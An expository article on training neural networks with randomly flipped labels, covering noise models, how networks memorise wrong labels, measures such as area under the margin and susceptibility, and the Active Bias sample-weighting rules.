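# Sample selection and weighting in neural networks trained on randomly flipped labels

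## How labels get flipped and why networks come to fit them

Label noise means wrong labels in a machine-learning model's training data. Human annotators make mistakes, and so do programs that label a picture from the text around it on a web page. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) puts the share of wrong labels in real datasets at between 8.0% and 38.5%. A large neural network can fit every label in its training set, including the wrong ones, and its accuracy on new data usually falls when it does.

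One family of remedies leaves the labels as they are and changes how much each training example counts. Sample selection drops some examples, and sample weighting scales each example's influence. Both usually depend on an example's difficulty (how badly the network currently fits its label) or its uncertainty (how much the network's predictions for it vary).

### How a network learns from labels

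Classification means assigning each input to one of c classes. Papers on this subject often use two image datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small colour photographs for training, with 5,000 in each of ten classes such as cat, dog and truck. Each dataset also has 10,000 test images, which researchers use only to measure accuracy.

For each input the network computes a score z(k) for every class k. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)), which are positive and sum to 1. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. The cross-entropy loss measures the fit to the given label ỹ as ℓ = −log p(ỹ). A probability of 0.9 for the given label gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of about 3. The formula doesn't use the true class, so the loss is computed the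 same way whether the given label is right or wrong.

Training usually uses stochastic gradient descent, which draws a small random batch of examples, computes their average loss, and moves the network's parameters a short step in the direction that lowers it. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. The slope of the loss with respect to the score of the given label is p(ỹ) − 1, so its size is nearly 1 for a badly fitted example and almost 0 for a well fitted one.

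### Noise models and their conventions

Nobody knows all the labeling errors in most real datasets, so researchers take a clean dataset and replace some of its labels with wrong classes. The replaced labels and their examples are called flipped, and all other examples are called clean. The noise rate τ is the fraction of training labels that are wrong.

Labels are flipped according to a noise transition matrix T, whose entry Tᵢⱼ is the probability that an image of true class i receives the label j. Each row sums to 1, and the diagonal entries are the probabilities that a label stays correct. The probability of a flip depends only on the image's true class, so a blurred photo of a cat is no more likely to be mislabeled than a sharp one. Song and colleagues regard noise that also depends on the individual image as more realistic but harder to model.

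Symmetric noise spreads errors evenly across the wrong classes, with Tᵢᵢ = 1 − τ and Tᵢⱼ = τ/(c − 1) for j ≠ i. Asymmetric noise makes some wrong classes more likely than others. In its strictest form, pair noise, all the errors from one class go to a single other class. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao et al., 2018) uses pair noise to imitate annotators who confuse only very similar classes.

For the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of one class, the common recipes give these counts:

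| Recipe | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 40%, true class excluded | 3,000 | about 222 in each of nine classes | 40% |
| Symmetric, 40%, redrawn from all ten classes | 3,200 | 200 in each of nine classes | 36% |
| Pair, 45% | 2,750 | 2,250 in one class | 45% |

Pair noise at 45% is much harder than the symmetric noise, although its rate is barely higher, because the correct label outnumbers the next most common label by only 2,750 to 2,250, compared with more than thirteen to one under symmetric noise. The noise rate τ must also be low enough for the correct label to remain the most common. Under symmetric noise with c classes, this requires 1 − τ to exceed τ/(c − 1), so τ must be below (c − 1)/c, or 90% with ten classes. Under pair noise, τ must be below 50%. *Self-paced Resistance Learning against Overfitting on Noisy Labels* (2021) gives both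 bounds.

The second row of the table reflects a difference in how researchers choose the new labels. Some choose only from the wrong classes. Others redraw the labels of the selected examples from all classes, so with ten classes about a tenth of the redrawn labels are correct by chance. The share of wrong labels is then the nominal rate times (c − 1)/c, where c is the number of classes. A nominal rate of 40% gives 36% wrong labels with ten classes and 39.6% with a hundred. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) calls the two versions "symm-exc" and "symm-inc", for excluding and including the true class.

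At high rates, whether a redrawn label can be the true class decides whether the task is possible at all. *DivideMix* (2020) introduced a training method for noisy labels and tested it at nominal rates up to 90%, with labels redrawn from all ten classes. At 90%, only 81% of the labels are actually wrong, so 19% of the examples in each class have the correct label and 9% have each of the wrong ones. An 18-layer network with ordinary training still reached 42.7% test accuracy at its best epoch. If the same 90% had been flipped only to wrong classes, the labels would have been spread evenly over all ten classes, and no method could have beaten guessing.

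The quoted rate of asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10 can be higher than the share of training labels that are wrong. The usual map, as in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019), relabels some trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes and deer as horses, and flips labels between cats and dogs. *Drainage* (2025) still uses a map of this kind, at rates from 0.2 to 0.45. Only five of the ten classes lose any labels, so when the quoted rate applies within those classes, "40% asymmetric noise" means that 20% of all training labels are wrong.

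### Networks can fit labels that carry no information

The modern discussion starts from an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one and trained standard networks on the result, without changing the optimiser's settings. Because the random labels had no relation to the images, a network could fit them only by memorising them. A small version of Inception, a convolutional image network with about 1.6 million parameters, reached 100% accuracy on the training set but 9.78% on test images, about what guessing would give. Trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training set, and it scored 85.75% on test images.

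The result held on the much larger ImageNet dataset, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A bigger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Training on random labels took longer than on true ones, but only by a small constant factor.

Standard methods for preventing overfitting did little to stop networks from fitting random labels. With weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels. The one exception was AlexNet, an older architecture, which failed to converge on random CIFAR-10 labels with weight decay.

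Zhang and colleagues' experiment with partly random labels is the most relevant to label noise. They gave each label a probability p of being redrawn at random from all classes and raised p from 0 to 1. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level, while their test error rose steadily towards 90%. Networks trained on partly random labels therefore still learned something that generalized, even though they had also fitted every wrong label.

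A theorem in the same paper shows that capacity is no obstacle to fitting flipped labels, since a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labelling of n examples with d input values each. For CIFAR-10, cropped as in these experiments, that is about 102,000 parameters, and every network tested on it had more than a million. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that these networks' good accuracy on natural data cannot come from an ability to represent only simple functions.

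### What the network fits first

A network that eventually fits every example may still fit some earlier than others. To test this, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained a network 100 times for one epoch each, with new random parameters and a new shuffling of the data each time, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data, the network classified many examples correctly almost every time and others incorrectly almost every time. When random pixels replaced the images, error rates differed between examples no more than expected by chance. Real images with random labels gave a result between these two, which suggests that the network used some shared patterns even there.

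Arpit and colleagues then gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training data on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before accuracy on the training set became high, and then fell. Over the same period the learned function grew more complex, in that an imperceptible change to the pixels could make the network put more and more of the images in another class. They concluded that networks learn simple patterns first and fit the noise afterwards. They also qualified the earlier finding on safeguards, since dropout in particular slowed the fitting of random labels without lowering accuracy on real data.

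Their evidence for the order came mostly from overall accuracy curves. Later experiments track the flipped examples themselves. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained a network with two hidden layers on MNIST for 200 epochs, with ten runs at each noise rate. They used symmetric noise, drawing each flipped label uniformly from the nine wrong classes. They counted a flipped example as memorised when the network predicted the wrong label it had been given.

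| Noise rate | Best test accuracy | Epoch of the best | Epoch when half the flipped examples are memorised | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 109 | – | 98.5% |
| 20% | 97.3% | 6 | 18 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 5 | 20 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4 | 21 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3 | 23 | 20.0% |

At 40% noise and epoch 5, the network predicted the true class for 95.7% of the flipped examples, although it had never seen their true labels. By the end of training, it had memorised the flipped labels of 98% of them. Final test accuracy is only slightly above the share of correct labels in the training set, roughly as expected if the network gives new images the same mixture of right and wrong labels. Test accuracy also falls on CIFAR-10, though by less. In *DivideMix*, ordinary training at a nominal 50% symmetric noise reached 79.4% test accuracy at its best epoch and 57.9%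 over the last ten epochs.

The slope of the loss explains much of this order. Early in training, 3,000 correctly labelled cats all pull the parameters towards "cat", while the 2,000 flipped ones pull towards nine different classes, so the network learns the shared pattern first. Once it fits the clean examples, their pull fades. If it gives each clean cat a probability of 0.99 for its label and each flipped cat 0.01, the clean cats exert a total pull of 30 on the scores of their labels and the flipped cats exert 1,980. Training from then on consists largely of fitting the flipped labels.

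By the same reasoning, pair noise should shorten the first phase, because the wrong labels also agree with one another. *DivideMix* reports this on CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise. After ten epochs of ordinary training, the network had overfitted and most examples had a loss near zero, so the loss no longer separated clean examples from flipped ones.

The same order also appears outside image classification. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studies language models trained on sums, some of which had wrong answers. By about step 4,000, the models gave the true answer to almost all of the sums with wrong answers, and only later did they memorise the wrong answers. Their accuracy on new sums stayed near perfect even after they had memorised the errors.

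Networks trained in the usual way fit clean examples before mislabeled ones, but this order can reverse under full-batch training, which computes each step from the entire training set. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks trained this way on modular arithmetic fitted the wrong labels faster than the clean ones from the start, as did a three-layer network on MNIST. The proposed explanation is that a flipped example can receive a larger correction than a clean one from the outset.

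In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 7,000 CIFAR-10 images, of which 1,400 were automobiles with random cat or dog labels. Small and shallow networks got worse late in training, as the usual account predicts. Large, deep convolutional networks reached their best test accuracy after they had fitted every random label, and further training lowered it only slightly. The pattern persisted when randomly labelled cats and dogs replaced the automobiles.

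*Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021), a republication with a survey of later work, similarly remarks that fitting noisy examples is not necessarily at odds with good accuracy on new data. The finding does not carry over directly to the benchmarks above. With only two classes, cats and dogs, about half of the random labels are right by chance, so randomising a fifth of the labels makes only about a tenth of them wrong. The 21-point loss in *DivideMix* also came from a deep network, but at a far higher noise rate.

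### Weights, selection and the two meanings of a high loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all n examples, each counting equally. Sample weighting gives every example its own multiplier wᵢ:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), ỹᵢ)

Here f is the network, θ is its parameters, and ỹᵢ is the given label of example xᵢ. The weight wᵢ scales the example's contribution to the gradient, so a weight of 0.5 halves it. Sample selection is the special case where every wᵢ is either 0 or 1. In most methods the weights change from epoch to epoch because they depend on the network's current state.

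If we could give clean examples a weight of 1 and flipped ones a weight of 0, the errors would only make the dataset smaller. But the true labels are unknown, and the most convenient evidence about them is the loss. Because networks usually fit shared patterns first, a low loss early in training suggests a correct label, so many selection methods keep the low-loss examples.

A high loss is harder to interpret, because it can come from a wrong label or from a correctly labelled but unusual example. Suppose one photograph shows a cat curled up so that it hardly looks like one, correctly labelled "cat", and another shows a dog wrongly labelled "cat". If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.05 for both, both losses are about 3 and both examples push the "cat" score up equally hard. The network needs the first example, which is hard but clean, to recognise unusual cats, while the second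 teaches it an error.

Dropping hard clean examples can lower accuracy on rare cases. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, describe evidence that memorising rare, atypical examples improves accuracy on similar ones. The evidence uses a memorisation score, which is the probability that the network predicts an example's label after training on it, minus the probability when the example is left out. A flipped example and a correctly labelled picture of an unusual cat both score high because the rest of the data doesn't lead the network to predict their labels.

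Boosting, a method that predates deep learning and repeatedly raises the weight of misclassified examples, tends to give wrongly labelled ones high weights. According to Song and colleagues, earlier researchers therefore filtered out the examples with the highest weights, but this also removed many correctly labelled ones.

Baygorrea and Gomes trained a network on MNIST, an easy dataset, with 40% label noise. At epoch 5, its prediction differed from the given label on about 24,500 of the 60,000 training images. At least 23,000 of these images had flipped labels, and between 500 and 1,300 were clean. Dropping them all would remove nearly every wrong label but also the hardest correctly labelled digits, while a rule that favoured them would train the network almost entirely on wrong labels. Hard clean examples are presumably much more common on CIFAR-10, where an ordinary network at 50% noise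 still misclassified a fifth of the test images at its best epoch.

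## How overfitting to flipped labels is measured

Suppose a training set has 10,000 images, 4,000 of them with flipped labels. After training, a network predicts the given label for 5,900 of the 6,000 clean images and 3,000 of the 4,000 flipped ones. Its training accuracy, the share of all images whose given label it predicts, is 8,900 in 10,000, or 89%. Its memorisation, the same share among the flipped images alone, is 75%.

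Computing training accuracy requires only the given labels, but the result combines fitting clean images with fitting flipped ones, which usually have opposite effects on test accuracy. A training accuracy of 60% on this dataset could mean that a network fits every clean image and no flipped ones, or that it fits all 4,000 flipped images and only 2,000 clean ones. Memorisation distinguishes these cases, but computing it requires knowing which labels are wrong.

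### What becomes of the flipped examples

The network can be right or wrong on the 1,000 flipped images it did not memorise. If it predicts the true class for 800 of them and some third class for the other 200, it has overridden a wrong label on the 800 and made ordinary mistakes on the 200.

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, plotted this three-way split for every epoch of training. They trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random, and separately plotted the share of clean examples it predicted correctly. Under ordinary training, the network's predictions for the flipped images moved from the true class to the wrong label, as on MNIST. Their method adds a term to the loss that steers the network towards its earlier predictions. With this term, the network kept predicting the true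 class for most flipped images.

Low memorisation does not always mean that a network is robust to flipped labels. An untrained network with ten classes predicts the given wrong label for about a tenth of the flipped images by chance, so its memorisation is as low as that of a very robust network. Splitting the predictions into the true class, the given class and the other classes distinguishes the two, because the untrained network puts about 80% of the flipped images in the other classes.

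Counting predictions also has drawbacks. An image with a probability of 0.51 for the wrong label and 0.49 for the true class counts as fully memorised. A network can also predict a wrong label without having memorised it. If a cat that looks like a dog is labelled "dog", the network might have predicted "dog" even without that image in the training set. Such cases should be more common under pair noise between similar classes. The leave-one-out memorisation score from the previous section would distinguish these cases from memorisation, but it requires training many networks.

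### The best epoch and the last one

The usual measure of overfitting to flipped labels is the gap between test accuracy at the best epoch and at the end of training. Measuring it requires a test set with correct labels, but not knowledge of which training labels are wrong. In Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST runs with 40% noise, test accuracy fell from 96.5% at the best epoch to 65.9% at the end of training, a gap of 30.6 points.

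A small gap between peak and final accuracy can have several causes. A network that never exceeds 50% accuracy has no gap because it has nothing to lose. The large networks of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also had almost no gap, although they had fitted every random label. The gap also depends on the length of training, because a run that ends soon after the peak leaves little time for memorisation.

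Many papers report only the best test error or only the test error at the end of training. *Active Bias* (Chang, Learned-Miller and McCallum, 2017) tabulates the lowest test error after any epoch in each run, averaged over the runs. Its appendix also gives the average test error over the last ten epochs and the lowest training error. The table shows all three measures for MNIST with the labels of 10% of the images randomly reassigned. Each row is a rule for choosing which examples get larger weights.

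| Examples with larger weights | Test error, best epoch | Test error, last ten epochs | Lowest training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0.81% | 1.15% | 6.21% |
| Difficult | 0.92% | 1.59% | 0.29% |
| Easy | 0.72% | 0.80% | 9.01% |
| High variance of predictions | 0.61% | 0.84% | 7.93% |
| Close to the decision threshold | 0.63% | 0.85% | 8.02% |

On noisy MNIST, the only dataset whose labels Chang and colleagues corrupted, which rule does better depends on the epochs compared. At the best epoch, the rule that favours high variance does better than the one that favours easy examples by 0.11 points. Over the last ten epochs, the rule that favours easy examples does better by 0.04 points, which is four test images in 10,000. Chang and colleagues write that the best-epoch and last-ten-epoch results roughly follow the same trends, and this holds for most of their datasets.

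The last column hints at the reason. If the reassigned labels came from all ten classes, about 9% of the labels are wrong, and a network that fits every clean image and no flipped one has a training error of 9%. Favouring easy examples gives almost exactly that. Favouring difficult ones brings the training error down to 0.29%, so the network must have memorised nearly all the wrong labels. The variance rule falls in between, with perhaps an eighth of them memorised. (Training error works as a measure of memorisation here only because the networks fit nearly all the clean MNIST images.)

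Han and colleagues evaluate Co-teaching by averaging test accuracy over the last ten of 200 epochs, and they repeat each run five times. They also plot accuracy for every epoch, which shows both the peak and the later drop.

*Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?* (Shin, Ha and colleagues, 2020) introduces FOCI, a method that combines loss and uncertainty. It reports FOCI's accuracy at the best epoch under symmetric noise, but at the last epoch, averaged over three runs, under every other kind of noise. With 40% noise on CIFAR-10, FOCI scores 94.1% under symmetric noise and 86.2% under asymmetric noise. The eight-point difference does not measure how much harder asymmetric noise is, because the network, length of training, data augmentation and choice of epoch also changed.

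Choosing the epoch with the highest accuracy on clean test data hides overfitting, because accuracy usually peaks just before the wrong labels start to lower it. Measured this way, ordinary training on MNIST with 40% noise reaches 96.5%, only about two points below training on clean labels, and the score doesn't reflect whether a method prevents the later fall. Choosing the epoch this way also uses correct labels that the method is supposed to do without, and it favors unstable methods, since the maximum over 300 fluctuating epochs is higher than a typical value.

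The last epoch can be too harsh, though, because a practitioner may be able to stop early without any clean labels. Under symmetric noise with noise rate τ and c classes, a network with true accuracy A agrees with held-out noisy labels at the rate

(1 − τ)A + τ(1 − A)/(c − 1)

which rises with A as long as the correct label is the most common one. For the MNIST runs above, the formula gives 58% agreement at the best epoch and 41% at the last, a fall that nobody would miss. Differences between two good methods are much smaller, and random variation in a small held-out set can swamp them.

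### Precision, recall and AUROC

For methods that select examples, the purity of the selection also matters. Suppose a method selects 5,000 of the 10,000 images in the worked example, and 4,800 of these are clean. Its label precision, the share of selected images that are clean, is 4,800/5,000 = 96%. Its recall, the share of all clean images that it selects, is 4,800/6,000 = 80%. Computing either one requires knowing which labels are wrong.

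Precision means little without the noise rate and the recall. If 6,000 of 10,000 images have clean labels, selecting at random gives about 60% precision, and selecting only the 500 easiest images might give 100% precision with a recall of about 8%. Han and colleagues report precision without recall, but this omission matters less for Co-teaching than for other methods. After its first epochs, Co-teaching keeps a share of examples equal to the assumed share of clean labels. If it keeps 6,000 images when 6,000 are clean, precision and recall are equal, because both are the number of clean images kept divided by 6,000.

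Methods with about the same label precision can differ in test accuracy. On MNIST with 50% symmetric noise, Co-teaching had about the same label precision as MentorNet, which trains on the low-loss examples of a single network. Co-teaching reached 91.32% test accuracy, while MentorNet reached 90.05%. Han and colleagues attribute the difference to Co-teaching's use of two networks. Label precision also does not distinguish a selection of easy clean examples from one that includes hard clean examples.

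Measuring selection in a method that weights examples requires a rule for which ones count as selected. Shin and colleagues count every example with a non-zero weight, so an example with a weight of 0.01 counts as much as one with a weight of 2. They left ordinary training and Active Bias out of the comparison because neither removes any examples. Measuring the share of the total weight on clean examples would work for those methods too.

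Some papers instead report precision and recall for detecting flipped labels. In the worked example, the method rejects 5,000 images, of which 3,800 are flipped and 1,200 are clean. Its precision at detecting flipped labels is 3,800/5,000 = 76%, and its recall is 3,800/4,000 = 95%. These figures describe the same selection as the 96% and 80% above.

All of these numbers depend on the method's cut-off. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, summarizes performance across all cut-offs. For a score such as the loss, it is the probability that a randomly drawn flipped example scores higher than a randomly drawn clean one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The curve plots the share of flipped examples that the detector rejects against the share of clean examples it rejects, as the cut-off moves. The worked example gives one point on the curve,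 where the detector rejects 95% of flipped examples and 20% of clean ones. Connecting that point to the two ends of the curve with straight lines would give an area of 0.875.

Because both axes are shares within a group, AUROC does not depend on the noise rate, so it can make a detector look more useful than it is. Suppose only 100 of the 10,000 images are flipped and the detector still rejects 95% of the flipped images and 20% of the clean ones. It then rejects 95 flipped images and 1,980 clean ones, so fewer than 5% of the rejected images have wrong labels. AUROC also depends on the epoch at which it is measured. With the loss as the score, it falls back towards 0.5 once the network has fitted all the labels, including the flipped ones.

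### Area under the margin

A score taken over the whole of training depends less on the choice of epoch. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, start from the margin, which is the network's score for the given label minus its highest score for any other class. The area under the margin, or AUM, is the average of this margin over T epochs:

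AUM(x, ỹ) = (1/T) Σₜ [z⁽ᵗ⁾(ỹ) − maxₖ≠ỹ z⁽ᵗ⁾(k)]

If a bird carries the label "dog", training on that one image raises its "dog" score, while training on all the other birds raises its "bird" score. Its margin, the "dog" score minus the highest other score, therefore stays negative for most of training. When Pleiss and colleagues followed one clean and one flipped CIFAR-10 image, the two margins crossed several times, but their running averages stayed apart after the first few epochs. The ranking of images by AUM, the margin averaged over training, hardly changed between network architectures, with a rank correlation of 98%.

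Ranking images by AUM still requires a cut-off, and zero is unsuitable because up to 40% of the clean images in CIFAR-100 had a negative AUM when 40% of the labels were wrong. The method therefore creates examples with labels that are certain to be wrong, by moving N/(c + 1) randomly chosen images into an invented extra class, where N is the number of images and c the number of classes. For a CIFAR-10 training set of 45,000, this is about 4,100 images. The network can fit these only by memorising them. The cut-off is the 99th percentile of their AUMs, and any other image at or below it counts as flipped. Training stops before the first cut in the learning rate, when memorisation would set in. A second run, with different images in the extra class, covers the images that were relabelled in the first. The method requires neither true labels nor a known noise rate.

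The cut-off fails when the wrong labels are too regular. Under 40% symmetric noise with ten classes, a network that has learned only how often each label goes with each kind of image gives a bird a probability of 0.6 for "bird" and 0.044 for each wrong class. The margin is a difference between two scores, so it equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. It is about 2.6 for a clean bird, −2.6 for a flipped one and −1.8 for a bird in the invented class, so a cut-off near −1.8 separates clean birds from flipped ones. Under 40% pair noise, the probabilities are 0.6 for "bird" and 0.4 for a single wrong class. The margins become 0.4 for clean birds and −0.4 for flipped ones, while the invented class stays at −1.8, so every flipped bird lies above the cut-off and passes as clean.

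Pleiss and colleagues explain their own results in essentially this way. Their recall was high at 20% asymmetric noise and poor at 30% and 40%. At 20% on CIFAR-10, a network trained on the data left after cleaning had a test error of 10.3%, close to the 9.2% of a network trained only on the clean examples. At 40%, the error was 41.3%, only slightly below the 43.7% from ordinary training. They measured all these errors without early stopping because they assume that no clean validation set exists.

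### Critical sample ratio

Arpit and colleagues found that the learned function grows more complex as a network fits noise. They measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, which uses no labels. They call an image x critical if the network predicts a different class for some input x̂ whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most r. The ratio is the share of critical images in a set, and it estimates how densely the network's decision boundaries run through the data. They set r to 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, which is too small a change for a person to see.

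The search for x̂ shifts every pixel by 0.25 in the direction given by the slope of the network's output, adds random noise, and then limits each pixel to within 0.3 of its original value. It repeats these steps until the predicted class changes or the iterations run out. The noise helps the search leave points where the slope is zero. The search can fail even when such an x̂ exists, so the measured ratio is a lower bound.

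The ratio was higher for noisier training sets, but it also rose gradually with clean labels, so an increase alone does not show memorisation. On training images the ratio rises and then falls, because training keeps increasing their distance from the boundary after the network has classified them correctly. Arpit and colleagues therefore measured it on held-out images.

The ratio is probably a poor way to compare different networks. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran, 2022) used small changes to images to attack networks trained on noisy CIFAR-10. The attacks' success rate did not correlate with how many wrong labels the networks had memorised. This evidence is indirect because the attack was not the search described above.

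### Susceptibility

Forouzesh and colleagues propose a different measure that requires no true labels, based on the observation that networks that have memorised wrong labels also learn new wrong labels quickly. They trained two copies of the same architecture, one on clean CIFAR-10 (95.36% test accuracy) and one with 50% label noise (58.35%). They then trained both on a single image of a deer labelled "cat". The noisy network predicted "cat" after 2 steps and the clean one after 99. When the new image was labelled correctly, the more accurate network typically learned it faster.

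Susceptibility, written ζ, turns this into a cheap running measurement:

1. Draw one batch of 128 images, from the training set or from unlabelled data, and give each image a label drawn at random from all the classes. Keep this batch for the whole run.
2. Train the network for one epoch in the usual way.
3. Compute its loss on the random batch.
4. Copy the network and train the copy on the random batch for a single step.
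5. Compute the copy's loss on the same batch and subtract it from the loss in step 3.
6. Average this drop with the drops from all earlier epochs. The result is ζ for this epoch.
7. Discard the copy and go back to step 2 with the original network.

As a formula, with W(s) for the parameters after epoch s, W̃(s+1) for those of the copy after its extra step, and Φ̃ for the loss on the random batch:

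ζ(t) = (1/t) Σₛ₌₁ᵗ [Φ̃(W(s)) − Φ̃(W̃(s+1))]

If the drops in the first three epochs are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, ζ goes from 0.1 to 0.1 to 0.2. The drops are averaged because many training schedules bring the learning rate close to zero at the end, when a single step hardly changes the loss. Averaging also makes ζ slow to reflect a sudden change.

Forouzesh and colleagues support the measure with a theoretical argument for very wide two-layer networks with two classes. They argue that the noisier the labels a network has already trained on, the lower its loss on random labels after a given number of further steps. They checked only numerically, on samples from datasets such as MNIST, that their bounds fall as the noise rises, so the argument is not a complete proof.

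The main test compares ζ with memorisation across many architectures and training settings. On CIFAR-10 with 50% noise, the correlation was 0.884. The noisy labels were redrawn from all the classes, including the correct one, so only about 45% of the training labels were wrong. With 10% noise, the correlation was 0.849 on CIFAR-100 but only 0.634 on CIFAR-10. Within a single run, ζ rose sharply when memorisation did, which suggests it could be used to decide when to stop training. For networks that hardly memorised, such as EfficientNet, ζ stayed low, which favoured training to the last epoch.

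A network that gives the same answer for every image has low susceptibility, so Forouzesh and colleagues combine susceptibility with training accuracy. They split the trained networks into four groups by whether ζ and training accuracy are above or below average, and recommend the group with high training accuracy and low ζ. The table shows the average test accuracy of each group. SVHN contains photos of house numbers, and Clothing1M contains a million clothing photos labeled from the accompanying text.

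| Dataset | High training accuracy, low ζ | High training accuracy, high ζ | Low training accuracy, low ζ | Low training accuracy, high ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50% noise | 76.0% | 70.6% | 52.5% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% noise | 47.1% | 41.0% | 22.7% | 39.1% |
| SVHN, 50% noise | 88.6% | 66.3% | 53.3% | 85.2% |
| Clothing1M | 61.8% | 57.9% | 51.3% | 51.4% |

The recommended group did best on every dataset. On CIFAR-10 it came close to the 77.9% that Forouzesh and colleagues got by choosing networks knowing exactly which labels were wrong. On Clothing1M they could compare only test accuracies, because nobody knows which of its training labels are wrong.

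The SVHN row shows a weakness of the dividing lines, since networks with low training accuracy and high ζ scored almost as well as the recommended ones. With 45% of the labels wrong, a perfect network that memorised nothing would have a training accuracy of 55%. If many of the other candidates have memorised most of the wrong labels, the average training accuracy is above 55%, and the perfect network is placed in a group with low training accuracy. How a network is classified therefore depends on which others are in the pool. Forouzesh and colleagues calculate that tuned dividing lines would have raised the CIFAR-10 result from 76% to 79.15%, but tuning them would require clean data.

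The obvious alternative to susceptibility is accuracy on held-out noisy labels. Forouzesh and colleagues compared how well the two methods rank networks by true test accuracy, using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely. With 128 held-out images, noisy validation accuracy reached 0.458 and their approach 0.890. With 10,000 images, noisy validation accuracy did better, at 0.956 against 0.914. The formula for noisy agreement given earlier explains the weak result for small sets. When 45% of labels are wrong, differences in true accuracy are halved, so a 4-point difference becomes 2 points, while chance alone moves the accuracy on 128 images by about 4 points. The comparison probably favours susceptibility somewhat, because its figure covers only the half of the networks that remain after the most susceptible ones are removed.

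ζ tracks memorisation, which noisy validation accuracy does not measure. But less memorisation does not always mean higher test accuracy. In the experiments with 10% noise, some networks memorised every flipped label and still had high test accuracy. Others fitted the clean examples equally well and memorised less, but they did no better on the test images, and some did worse.

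## Easy, hard and uncertain examples compared: the Active Bias experiments

Before 2017, researchers gave opposite advice on which examples a network should concentrate on. Curriculum learning presents easy examples before hard ones, in an order fixed in advance from prior knowledge. Self-paced learning picks easy examples by how well the model currently fits them, so the order changes during training. *Self-Paced Curriculum Learning* points out that curriculum learning ignores feedback from the learner and that self-paced learning cannot use prior knowledge.

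Kumar, Packer and Koller (2010) introduced self-paced learning in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*. Each round selects the currently easy examples and updates the parameters, and the selection grows until it covers the whole dataset. Meng, Zhao and Jiang (2015) later proved, in *What Objective Does Self-paced Learning Indeed Optimize?*, that this procedure minimises a hidden objective with a different loss function. In the simplest version, an example is used only while its loss ℓ is below a threshold λ, which amounts to replacing ℓ with min(ℓ, λ). If λ is 2, a flipped example with a loss of 3 has no effect on the parameters, and neither does a hard clean example with the same loss. If λ rises above 3, both affect the parameters again.

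Hard example mining instead favours examples with a high loss, because well fitted examples contribute almost nothing to the gradient. This can speed up training on clean data. Choosing between the two strategies requires knowing how noisy the labels are, and practitioners usually don't know this.

Chang and colleagues looked for a rule that would work in both situations. They proposed favouring uncertain examples, which the network sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. The idea comes from active learning, which studies which unlabelled examples are most worth labelling. Their experiments compared this rule with consistently favouring easy examples and consistently favouring difficult ones. They had also tried self-paced learning on CIFAR-10, but it usually had little effect and was sometimes sensitive to the schedule.

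### Four weighting rules

Every time an example passes through the network in training, the method stores the probability that the network gives to the example's label. This needs no extra passes, because training computes the probability anyway. Write p̄ᵢ for the average of the stored probabilities of example i, Vᵢ for their variance and mᵢ for their number. The four rules compute these scores:

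| Rule | Score of example i |
|---|---|
| Difficulty | 1 − p̄ᵢ + ε |
| Easiness | p̄ᵢ + ε |
| Prediction variance | √(Vᵢ + Vᵢ²/(mᵢ − 1)) + ε |
| Threshold closeness | p̄ᵢ(1 − p̄ᵢ) + ε |

The sample weight is the score divided by the average score, so the weights average 1 and the overall learning rate stays the same. The term Vᵢ²/(mᵢ − 1) allows for the error in estimating a variance from a short history. With five stored probabilities, it raises the score by at most about 3%. The constant ε keeps examples whose score would otherwise be near zero from dropping out of training.

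Suppose three images carry the label "cat". One is an ordinary cat, with an average probability of 0.95 for its label. One is a curled-up cat, with 0.5. The third is a dog with a flipped label, and its average is 0.05. Without ε, the three images share the total weight as follows:

| Image | Average probability of "cat" | Difficulty | Easiness | Threshold closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 0.95 | 3% | 63% | 14% |
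| Curled-up cat | 0.5 | 33% | 33% | 72% |
| Dog labelled "cat" | 0.05 | 63% | 3% | 14% |

Weighting by difficulty puts most of the weight on the example with the wrong label. Weighting by easiness nearly removes that example, but gives most of the weight to a cat that the network already recognises. Threshold closeness multiplies the difficulty and easiness scores, so the weight is highest when the network's predicted probability for the given label is 0.5, and the curled-up cat gets the most weight.

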